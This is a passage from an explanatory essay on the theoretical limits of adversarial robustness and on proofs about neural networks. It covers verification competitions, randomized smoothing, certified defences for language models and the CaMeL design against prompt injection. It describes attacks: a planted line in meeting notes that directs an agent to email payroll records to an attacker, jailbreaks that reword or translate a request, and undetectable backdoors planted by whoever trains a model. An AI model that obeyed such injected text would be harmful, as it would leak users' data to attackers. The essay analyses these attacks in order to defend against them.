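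The extra images do not all need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into one part for wrong answers on ordinary inputs and another for answers that change under attack, which can be checked without labels. It shows that robust learning can be almost as easy as ordinary learning if there are enough unlabelled examples. This is consistent with the record on CIFAR-10, where unlabelled photographs and later synthetic images accounted for much of the improvement after 2017.

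More data may not remove the loss in clean accuracy, though. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves for two simple kinds of data that additional examples can make an adversarially trained model fall further behind an ordinary one on unaltered inputs, and works out if and when the gap starts to close. Tsipras and colleagues had seen something similar in real images. Adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but reduced it with the full training sets.

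### More parameters

A model generally needs about $n$ adjustable parameters to fit $n$ labels. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that it needs about $d$ times as many to fit them smoothly, where $d$ is the number of values in each input.

They assume that the labels contain some randomness, with variance $\sigma^2$, that the inputs cannot explain. They also assume that the model has $P$ parameters of moderate size and that its output changes smoothly with them. If its average squared error on the training data is lower than $\sigma^2$ by an amount $a$, it must have fitted some of the noise, and then with high probability

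$$\text{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{a}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{P}}.$$

Here $\text{Lip}(f)$ is the model's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change to the input, and $\gtrsim$ ignores constant and logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10, where $n$ is 50,000 and $d$ is 3,072, the square root is about 55 for a model with 50,000 parameters and falls to 1 at about 154 million parameters.

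The remaining assumption is isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. It means that a smooth function gives nearly the same output on almost every input. In symbols, if $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ and average value $\bar f$, then

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-\bar f| \ge t\,\big] \le 2\,e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$$

for some constant $c$. A smooth function chosen before seeing the data therefore can't match random labels of +1 and −1 except by extraordinary luck. The probability that it fits all $n$ of them is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $P$ parameters can produce roughly $e^P$ meaningfully different functions, again ignoring logarithms. For at least one of these to fit, $P$ has to be at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the bound above. Nobody can improve the result much, because Bubeck and Sellke also describe a model with $n(d+1)$ parameters that fits the data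 smoothly by adding up a gentle bump at each training input.

Bubeck and Sellke then made a comparison with real networks that they called "highly speculative". In earlier experiments on MNIST, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, so they replaced $d$ with an effective dimension between 15 and 150. This gave a requirement of one to ten million parameters, which is closer to the experimental results than the roughly 60,000 needed just to fit the labels.

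Bubeck and Sellke assumed that ImageNet's effective dimension was about a hundred times lower than the number of values in an image, and estimated that a robust network would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. The robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion, so they may have been too small. But Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. With 14 million images, a robust network would then need only about 560 million parameters, which some of those networks already had. The prediction depends almost entirely on the effective dimension, which nobody knows how to measure reliably.

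The theorem's hidden constants also matter. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives them explicitly, including a factor of 1/512. For a model with 50,000 parameters and normally distributed inputs matching CIFAR-10 in size and number, the theorem's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is at most about 0.1. Typical inputs in this setting are about 1.4 apart, so any function that gives −1 on one and +1 on another has a constant of at least 1.4. The theorem therefore describes how size and smoothness trade off as problems grow, but it gives no new information about a particular network of this size.

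*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes some of the assumptions, but the law still applies only to models that fit the noise in their training data. An engineer can avoid this limit by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which stopping early did help robustness. Shalizi's complaint about Lipschitz constants also applies, since a function may be steepest far from any photograph. Ordinary training may not find a smooth fit even when the network is large enough for one.

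### Most points are near an error

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) looked for the simplest task that has adversarial examples. Each input lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must identify which. Comparing the input's distance from the centre with 1.15 classifies every input correctly.

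"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network trained on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point lay on. The network made no errors on 20 million test points. But when an attack moved points along the inner sphere, which could not change the correct answer, it found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

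A theorem explains why such rare errors are so close. If a classifier is right on a share $s$ of the inner sphere in $d$ dimensions, where $s$ is at least one half, then the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(s)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(s)$ is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $s$. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this is $2.33/22.4$, or about 0.1. To double the distance, the error rate has to fall from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

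The proof uses a classical result about spheres, that errors are as far as possible from everything else when they all lie in one round cap, like the ice around the North Pole. On a globe, a cap with 1% of the surface is far from most places. But in 500 dimensions, almost the entire surface lies within a narrow band around the equator, so a cap containing even 1% of it must reach nearly to the equator, which puts it only a short distance from most points.

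Under the theorem, a classifier on these spheres can be robust, but only if it is extraordinarily accurate. A perfect classifier has no adversarial examples of this kind. Gilmer and colleagues got a perfect one with a network suited to the task and unlimited training data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that gives a near-perfect robust classifier for this task from a modest amount of data.

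Gilmer and colleagues also checked whether MNIST has the same geometry. They constructed a set of "errors" that contained 1% of the digits but was as far as possible from the rest. The average distance to this set was 6.59, compared with 1.3 to the errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate. Errors can be this far away because the digits vary much more in some directions than in others. MNIST networks could therefore become much more robust without becoming more accurate, and adversarial training has already done this to some extent.

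Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar theorem for the cube of all images whose values run from 0 to 1. Let $U$ be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, where images spread evenly over the whole cube have density 1. For any class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube, a random image of that class is either misclassified or within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ of an image with a different label, with probability at least

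$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

If ten classes divided the cube evenly, $U$ would be 10, and the formula would give 99.7% at a distance of 1. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, a distance of 1 is a change of less than 5 steps out of 255 in each value.

Real classes, however, fill less than a tenth of the cube. The usual budget of 8 steps permits a Euclidean change of at most 1.74, and at that distance the formula becomes negative once $U$ exceeds about two billion. A class reaches that density if 31 of its 3,072 values always stay in the darker half of their range. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, which makes the true density far higher. The bound is weaker still for attackers limited by maximum change, since at 8 steps it is negative even for images spread evenly.

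Shafahi and colleagues point out that adding pixels does not by itself change the fundamental limit on robustness, relative to the size of the image. If every pixel of an MNIST digit becomes a block of four identical pixels, the image has four times as many values, but the density $U$ rises just enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions. They suggest that CIFAR-10 networks are more fragile than networks trained on enlarged digits of nearly the same size because CIFAR-10's photographs vary in more complicated ways.

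The two theorems also define adversarial examples differently, as *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explains. Gilmer and colleagues count only inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Shafahi and colleagues count any nearby input that the classifier labels differently, even if the new label is correct because the altered image belongs to another class. Their theorem therefore applies even to a perfect classifier, and it partly shows that classes spread widely over the cube must come very close to one another.

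*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that similar geometry produces adversarial examples even in untrained networks with random weights. Whether this geometry limits what training can achieve on photographs depends on how photographs are distributed, which nobody knows. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, proposed estimating the limit from a collection of images instead of assuming a mathematically convenient distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, calls the sphere result "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible".

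### A robust classifier that nobody can find

Finding a robust classifier may take too much computation, even when one exists and there are enough examples to identify it. In 2018, Bubeck and colleagues described tasks where this happens although an ordinary classifier is easy to learn.

A made-up example shows how a robust classifier can exist but be too hard to learn. Suppose every image contains its label twice, once as a faint pattern that anyone can learn to read, and once in bold marks encrypted with a secret key. An attacker can erase the faint pattern with a small change but can't alter the bold marks. Someone with the key can read the marks and classify every image correctly, so a robust classifier exists. Someone who has only labelled images will easily learn the faint pattern, but to learn to read the bold marks they would have to break the encryption.

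The argument relies on the same unproved assumptions as everyday cryptography. It also describes a worst case, since we have no reason to think that ordinary photographs contain anything like a cipher. Still, it shows that an existence proof, such as the one for well-separated images, doesn't guarantee that any practical training method will succeed. Computational hardness can also protect the defender, because an adversarial example is harmless if no attacker can find it. Shafahi and colleagues list this among the ways to escape their theorem.

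Two further results about checking models use methods from cryptography. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that whoever trains a model can plant flaws that no feasible amount of testing will detect. A company that buys a model from someone it does not trust therefore can't rely on tests alone. In 2025, Ball and colleagues showed that a filter with less computing power than the model it guards cannot catch every harmful prompt, because an attacker can disguise a request so that only the model can decode it. These results show that such failures are possible in principle, but not how often they occur.

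### A theorem about filters for language models

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, tried to prove a limit for defences that rewrite a user's prompt before a language model reads it. Let $h(x)$ be a score for how harmful the model's response to prompt $x$ is, with responses counting as safe if the score is below a threshold $\tau$. A defence is a function $D$ that turns each prompt into another one. They consider three properties:

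- The defence is continuous if similar prompts have similar rewrites.
- It preserves usefulness if it leaves every safe prompt unchanged, so $D(x) = x$ whenever $h(x) < \tau$.
- It is complete if the response to every rewritten prompt is safe, so $h(D(x)) < \tau$ for every $x$.

They proved that no defence can have all three if some prompts are safe, others are unsafe, the score is continuous, and the space of prompts is connected (roughly, all in one piece).

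The proof is easy to follow if prompts are numbers from 0 to 1, the score of a prompt is the number itself, and the threshold is 0.5. The defence has to leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Since it is continuous, it has to leave 0.5 unchanged too. But 0.5 is not below the threshold, so the defence is not complete.

Bhatt and colleagues checked the mathematics with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, so the doubt is whether the assumptions fit real systems. Text is not connected, because any two different prompts differ by at least a character, with nothing in between. On a finite set of separate prompts, every function is continuous, and a defence can easily have all three properties. Bhatt and colleagues themselves give an example with one safe prompt, one unsafe prompt, and a defence that replaces the unsafe prompt with the safe one.

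The paper answers this objection by drawing a continuous surface through the scores of real prompts, as one draws a smooth curve through separate points on a graph. The theorem then applies to the surface, but the point that the defence fails to fix may lie between real prompts and match no text that anyone could type.

A version of the theorem for finite sets shows that a complete defence that preserves usefulness must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This is hardly a limitation, since a filter that replaces every dangerous request with "Please decline politely" does this and works as intended.

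Refusal also breaks the continuity assumption. In the example with numbers, a defence that leaves everything below 0.5 unchanged and replaces everything else with 0 is useful and complete, but it isn't continuous, because 0.4999 stays the same and 0.5 jumps to 0. Systems that block requests, such as Anthropic's classifiers, make this kind of jump. The paper's introduction lists classifiers that flag suspicious prompts among the defences it addresses, but its statement of scope excludes blocklists, output filters and systems that may reject a request.

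Even where the theorem applies, the failure it guarantees may be mild. The prompt that the defence fails to fix is exactly at the threshold, and a cautious developer can set the threshold where responses are still harmless. To prove that some prompts stay clearly unsafe, Bhatt and colleagues also have to assume that harmfulness rises steeply near that point compared with how far the defence can lower it.

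Their experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, confirms how much the continuity assumption matters. They sorted prompts into a grid by how indirectly each one asked for something harmful and how strongly it appealed to authority. Of the 82 cells with data, 66 were unsafe. Their main check used a "defence" that changes nothing, so all 66 cells stayed unsafe. They also tried moving each unsafe prompt a limited distance towards a safe cell, which is not a continuous operation. With a limit of one grid step, 55 cells remained unsafe, and with a limit of eight, none did.

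In one test, a continuous defence moved every prompt in a direction that hardly changes the harmfulness score, and left 68 cells unsafe on a smoothed version of the grid. The theorem predicted only three of these failures, so most of them came from the choice of a weak defence.

None of this makes prompt filters reliable. A filter that jumps at the threshold works perfectly only if it correctly identifies the prompts that are over the threshold. Re-tests of published defences show that this is hard when an attacker chooses the wording, which is a different difficulty from the one the theorem concerns.

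### Whether human vision is a counterexample

Developers can avoid the limits in most of these theorems by collecting more data, using a larger model, reducing the error rate, accepting lower accuracy on clean inputs or letting the system refuse to answer. These remedies are possible but may be difficult in practice, which would help explain why robustness has lagged behind accuracy. The limits involving computation and hidden flaws are harder to avoid, but they concern tasks or models constructed to be difficult. None of these theorems shows that attacks on ordinary photographs must always succeed.

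People often cite human vision as evidence that robust recognition is possible, since we recognise objects accurately and the changes that fool a network hardly affect us. Schmidt and colleagues used this evidence to criticise an earlier theorem by Fawzi and colleagues, which limits the robustness of every classifier on images from certain generators. That limit would apply to human vision too, so Schmidt and colleagues argued that it can't explain why networks do so much worse than people.

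Tsipras and colleagues doubted that people are the perfect classifiers this argument requires. On some benchmarks people are less accurate than networks, possibly because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. Human vision might then face the same trade-off as the networks, but with more robustness and less accuracy. In their artificial task, a person would be like the rule that uses only the strong feature and gets 95% right with or without an attack.

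The comparison also unfairly favours people, because no one can calculate the gradient of a person's visual system and use it to attack that person directly. Some images altered to fool machines still misled people in the CIFAR-10 labelling test.

If human vision is as robust as it seems, an accurate recogniser of everyday objects need not be defeated by small changes. This would still be consistent with the theorems about data and parameters, since a person learns from years of continuous visual experience and has a very large brain. It also wouldn't show how to train a network that sees the same way.

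## Proofs about trained networks and the software around them

Proving something about one trained network is a more modest goal than proving a theorem about every possible network. After training, the parameters are fixed numbers and the network is just a long formula, so engineers can try to prove that it gives an acceptable output for every input in some set. They can also prove something about the ordinary software around the network without proving anything about the network itself.

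### Networks that advise aircraft

The best-known early proofs are about ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had relied on a table of the best action in each situation, but the table took up over 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove that these networks behave as intended.

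Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Engineers had tested an earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the inputs vary continuously, so an error could lie between the tested points.

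Each network has 300 nodes, called ReLUs, that compute $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of values from the previous layer. A node is active if $z$ is positive and inactive otherwise. Once it is fixed which nodes are active, the network reduces to weighted sums, and linear programming, a standard method, can quickly determine whether any input breaks the property. But 300 nodes have $2^{300}$, or about $2\times10^{90}$, combinations of active and inactive nodes.

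Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, avoids most of these combinations. It searches for an input that breaks the property, and at first allows a node's output to be inconsistent with its input. It corrects these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a node into separate active and inactive cases only after correcting it five times. Each split narrows the range of values that other nodes can take. After splits on about 10% of the nodes, these ranges often determined whether each remaining node was active or inactive. If every case ends in a contradiction, Reluplex has proved that no input breaks the property.

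| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | Proved for all |
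| The advice is consistent within a particular region (six properties) | 1 for each | Four proved, one false, one out of time |

The 41 proofs in the first row together took about 110 hours. They were a large advance, because earlier specialised tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden nodes.

The one failure in the last row was a real fault. A network gave advice that disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain it. The 35 failures in the second row came from the networks' strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. The developers decided that this behaviour was acceptable and that the property was wrong.

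None of the ten properties states that the two aircraft will not collide. Proving that would also require a model of how both aircraft move after the advice is given, which Katz and colleagues left for later work. They also warned that Reluplex uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds results, so their proofs were not completely certain.

### Why no method is always fast

Katz and colleagues argued that checking such properties is NP-complete, so a method that was always fast would also solve a huge range of other problems that have no known fast method. Their argument turns a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a neural network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the aim is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a network can check this clause by computing

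$$y = 1 - \max\big(0,\ 1 - (a + b + (1-c))\big).$$

The result is 1 if at least one of the three conditions holds and 0 if none does. A final layer adds the results for all $n$ clauses. The total reaches $n$ only if every clause holds, so proving that it always stays below $n$ also proves that the puzzle has no solution.

But a network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. If every variable is one half, the three terms in each clause add up to 1.5, and the network counts every clause as true even when the puzzle is unsolvable. Katz and colleagues added a check to exclude such inputs, but as printed it does not exclude one half. Sälzer and Lange pointed out problems of this sort in the proof and repaired them in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. One check that works requires $x - \max(0, 2x-1)$ to be zero, which for $x$ from 0 to 1 is true only at 0 and 1.

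The repaired theorem shows that no method can be fast on every network unless all those other problems have fast solutions too. Like many worst-case results, it provides little information about the networks that people actually train.

### Bounding the output

A quicker approach is to calculate a range that certainly contains the output. If the whole range is acceptable, the proof is complete. A small example shows how this can fail. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden nodes:

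$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1+x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1+x_2-1), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2.$$

When both inputs are near 1, both nodes are active and $y$ is exactly 1. Suppose that we want to prove that $y$ stays above 0.5. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the lowest and highest value of each node separately:

| Change allowed in each input | Range of $h_1$ | Range of $h_2$ | Calculated range of $y$ | True value of $y$ |
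|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 to 2.4 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 1 |

The proof succeeds for changes of 0.1 and fails for changes of 0.2, although the claim is true in both cases. It fails because the calculation combines the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$, and no input produces both. The layer bounds of 2013 were loose for a similar reason.

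Newer verifiers track how each node depends on the inputs. Here they would record that $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 1$, and subtracting the second formula from the first gives $y = 1$ exactly.

This is harder when a node can be either active or inactive. Let each input change by 0.6, so that the sum $s = x_1 + x_2$ runs from 0.8 to 3.2. The second node is then inactive for some inputs and active for others. The verifier encloses it between two straight lines:

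$$\alpha\,(s-1)\ \le\ h_2\ \le\ \tfrac{2.2}{2.4}\,(s-0.8).$$

The upper line shows that $y$ is at least 0.8, which proves the claim. Interval arithmetic would give a lower limit of −1.4. The lower line is valid for any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. With $\alpha = 0$ the verifier can show only that $y$ is at most 3.2, but with $\alpha = 1$ it gets the true maximum of 1. A large network has an $\alpha$ to choose at every uncertain node, and the verifier can use gradient ascent to find the values that give the tightest bounds.

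If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem. It picks a node that could be active or inactive and treats the two cases separately, so a single straight line describes the node exactly in each. It discards every case that the bounds settle and splits the rest again. This method, called branch and bound, can in principle settle whether a property holds for any ReLU network, but the number of cases can double with each round of splitting.

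### The verification competition

Teams that write verifiers have competed every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. A tool earns points by proving the property or finding an input that breaks it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest round, which included networks of very different sizes:

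| Network | Parameters | Input values that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | 6 |
| Sentence classifier | about 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | about 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifier for TinyImageNet, small photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Two-level lattice networks, a special design | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
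| VGGNet-16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines optimised straight-line bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%) in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It had also won the year before, when it solved 2,575 problems, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. But the main track grew from 16 to 24 sets of problems between the two rounds, so the increase does not measure progress.

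Progress is clearer on ACAS Xu. Katz and colleagues took from seconds to days to check each of its properties, and the competition now allows 116 seconds.

The 94% depends on which problems people submit and which ones the entrants vote to count towards the main track. Many are easy by current standards. SuperSimple, an entry that only tries an ordinary attack and then calculates straight-line bounds without splitting, still solved 1,551 problems, or 46%. Parameter counts can also be a poor guide to difficulty. A lattice network with 67 million parameters has only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the input space into small pieces. VGGNet-16 has 138 million parameters and takes a full-sized photograph as input, but it contributed only 18 problems, some of which let the attacker change only one pixel.

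Verifiers are complicated programs and can be wrong. The organisers award 10 points for a right answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. In 2026 they counted one incorrect result from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 from a new tool called Agate. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, and Agate's designer blamed a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

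Most verifiers also calculate as if numbers had unlimited digits, but computers round them, so a proof may not hold for the network as it actually runs. In 2025 the organisers found inputs that broke a property on one computer but not on another because the two rounded differently. For 2026 they checked every counterexample on one fixed software setup, which made the results reproducible but did not remove the mismatch between exact and rounded arithmetic.

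For most problems, nobody knows the right answer in advance. If one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the organisers accept the proof, so a false one can go unnoticed. They therefore include some problems with known answers, such as networks built from 3-SAT puzzles, and others with counterexamples hidden where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them. A long-term goal is for every verifier to write out its proof so that a separate program can check it.

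Such proofs would be especially useful for Vibecheck, the tool that came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results from it. More capable AI can therefore also speed up assurance work. But people who have not read Vibecheck's code closely have little reason to trust its proofs unless they can check them independently.

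### Networks trained to be provable

An ordinary network is usually very hard to certify, so researchers train networks to be easier to certify. One method combines the loss under an actual attack with an upper bound on the worst possible loss, computed with interval arithmetic. Lowering this upper bound pushes the network towards parameters for which simple bounds are tight.

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six networks this way for the 2026 round. He described their certified accuracy as state of the art. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image:

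| Images and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps out of 255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
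| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At a budget of 2 steps, the wide CIFAR-10 network has lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but it may be more robust. It withstands every permitted change on between 60.28% and 74.61% of the images, compared with between 66.04% and 72.62% for the standard network. The verifier ran out of time on some images, so it did not establish which network is more robust. These unresolved images took about 35 days of computing time across all six networks.

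Better verifiers would hardly help at a budget of 8 steps, because only 1.34% of the images are unresolved for the standard network. Its true robust accuracy therefore can't be above 36.83%. The best network on RobustBench classifies 73.71% of images correctly under attack at the same budget, and 93.68% without an attack, so most of the gap comes from training. A network whose simple bounds stay tight at 8 steps classifies only 57% correctly without an attack. An operator has to choose between an accurate network with no proof and a much less accurate one with a proof that covers about a third of its inputs.

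### A vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found a way to get a guarantee without analysing the inside of the network at all. Their method adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. If the network answers "cat" on a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, and $p$ is above one half, the vote is certain to remain "cat" for every change shorter than

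$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in Euclidean distance, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse normal function from the theorem about spheres.

The formula comes from the case of a network that answers "cat" on one side of a flat boundary and "dog" on the other. If a share $p$ of the noisy copies lands on the "cat" side, the boundary is a distance $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the image. An attacker who moves the image straight towards the boundary by less than this distance leaves more than half of the copies on the "cat" side. Cohen and colleagues proved that a flat boundary is the worst case, so the same radius is safe for every other network.

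With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.33$, or about 1.16. The guarantee therefore covers changing one pixel value from black to white, which is a Euclidean distance of 1. It does not cover changing all 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour image by even one step out of 255, which is a distance of 1.52. Changing them all by 8 steps is a distance of about 12.2. To cover that with the same $p$, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 5.2 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and no network could recognise anything in the result.

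Nobody can measure $p$ exactly, so the method estimates it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that the certificate was wrong. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took almost two minutes on a graphics processor. The sample size also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, we can conclude only that $p$ is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of $3.8\sigma$. Doubling that radius with the same noise would take about 470 trillion copies, all with the same answer.

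The method works on a network of any size, since it only has to run the network. In 2019 it certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised this to 71% by using an image generator to remove the noise before classifying each copy. On CIFAR-10, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) reported over 70% at the same radius in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier*. These figures are not directly comparable with the 35.49% in the table above, because they use a different distance. Spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph, a change of length 0.5 alters each value by only a third of a step.

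### Certificates for language models

Text has no natural limit on how much an attacker may change it, so anyone certifying a language model must first choose one. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) considered an attacker who adds up to a fixed number of tokens to a harmful request. Their defence, erase-and-check, uses a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the prompt and on shortened versions of it, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

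Suppose the attacker may add up to 20 tokens to the end of a request. The defence checks the full prompt and the 20 versions with 1 to 20 tokens removed from the end. One of these 21 texts must be the original request. If the filter flags that request, the attack must fail, whichever tokens the attacker adds.

The number of checks grows quickly if the attacker can put tokens anywhere. For a prompt of 100 tokens with up to 3 inserted in unknown places, the defence has to check 166,751 versions. Extra checks also create more chances to reject a harmless prompt by mistake. Above all, the certificate covers only attacks that leave the original request intact, so it doesn't apply if the attacker rewords the request, translates it or spreads it over several messages, as many successful jailbreaks do. The proof also doesn't show that the filter is accurate, so the filter could miss even the plain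 request.

The competition's sentence classifier shows how far exact methods have got with language. It consists of two small networks, one that recognises people asking a chatbot whether it is a robot and one that deals with medical questions. A larger language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the small network classifies a version of that list reduced to 30 numbers. The researchers made many variants of each sentence, with misspellings, changed words and paraphrases, and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier then tries to prove that the network gives every point in the box the same label.

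This is a sensible way to choose a set of inputs, but a new paraphrase can fall outside the box, and most points inside it correspond to no sentence. The proof also does not cover the model that converts sentences into points, which does most of the interpreting.

Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, appear in the competition mostly as tiny image classifiers. The two vision transformers have two and three layers and classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Verifiers try to prove that the classifiers' answers stay the same when pixel values change by up to 1 step out of 255. Meta's 2024 language model Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, over five million times as many as either transformer and nearly 3,000 times as many as VGGNet-16. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* found that slight changes to images still mislead commercial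 models that read them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Size is only part of the difficulty. A classifier runs once and picks a label from a fixed list, while a language model runs again for every token it writes, with its earlier output as part of the new input. A proof about a 500-token answer would have to cover 500 runs and all the ways they might branch. It would also need a definition of a harmful answer precise enough for a computer to check.

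### Ordinary code around an untrusted model

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) avoided both difficulties in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. They assumed that an attacker can fool the language model, and based their guarantee on ordinary software that limits what a fooled model can do. Their system, CaMeL, is for agents, which are language models that use tools such as email and file storage.

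Suppose a user tells an agent, "Send Bob the document he asked for at our last meeting." Bob's address and the name of the document are in a shared file of meeting notes. An attacker with access to the file has added a line telling the agent to send the payroll records to his own address. An ordinary agent reads the notes and may obey. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. A language model that receives only the user's request writes a short program. The program opens the notes, extracts an address and a file name, fetches the file and emails it.
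2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time.
3. To extract the address and file name, the interpreter passes the notes to a second language model. This one can't use any tools and can only return the values requested.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people allowed to read it. Anything calculated from the notes keeps the label of the notes.
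5. Before it sends the email, the interpreter checks the labels against a written policy. A policy might permit an email only if the recipient already has permission to read the attachment. If the check fails, the interpreter stops or asks the user.

The attacker's line never reaches the model that writes the program, so it can't add a step. It can still cause the second model to return the attacker's address and the name of the payroll file. The program would then try to send the payroll records to the attacker, but the interpreter blocks this because the attacker doesn't have permission to read them. This check is the main improvement on a two-model design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. That design kept untrusted text away from the model in charge but did not track where each value came from.

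The guarantee is that text from an untrusted source can't change the program, and that no tool runs with values that violate the policy. It holds however easily the models are fooled, even for injections nobody has thought of yet. The argument doesn't depend on how a model responds to an input, so it needs no perturbation budget. As in differential privacy, defenders reason only about a mechanism they designed.

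This argument assumes that the interpreter has no bugs, that the labels are right, that the tools work as described, and that the user's request is honest. It also assumes that someone has written good policies. A policy that is too loose lets attacks through, and one that is too strict interrupts users so often that they may start approving everything without reading it.

Some attacks don't violate the policy. If Bob may read two documents, an attacker can get the agent to send him the wrong one. If the user asks for a summary of a web page, an instruction on the page can make the summary false, and the interpreter has no tool call to block. An attacker may also learn secrets indirectly. If a program opens an outside web page once for each unread message, the owner of that page can count the messages.

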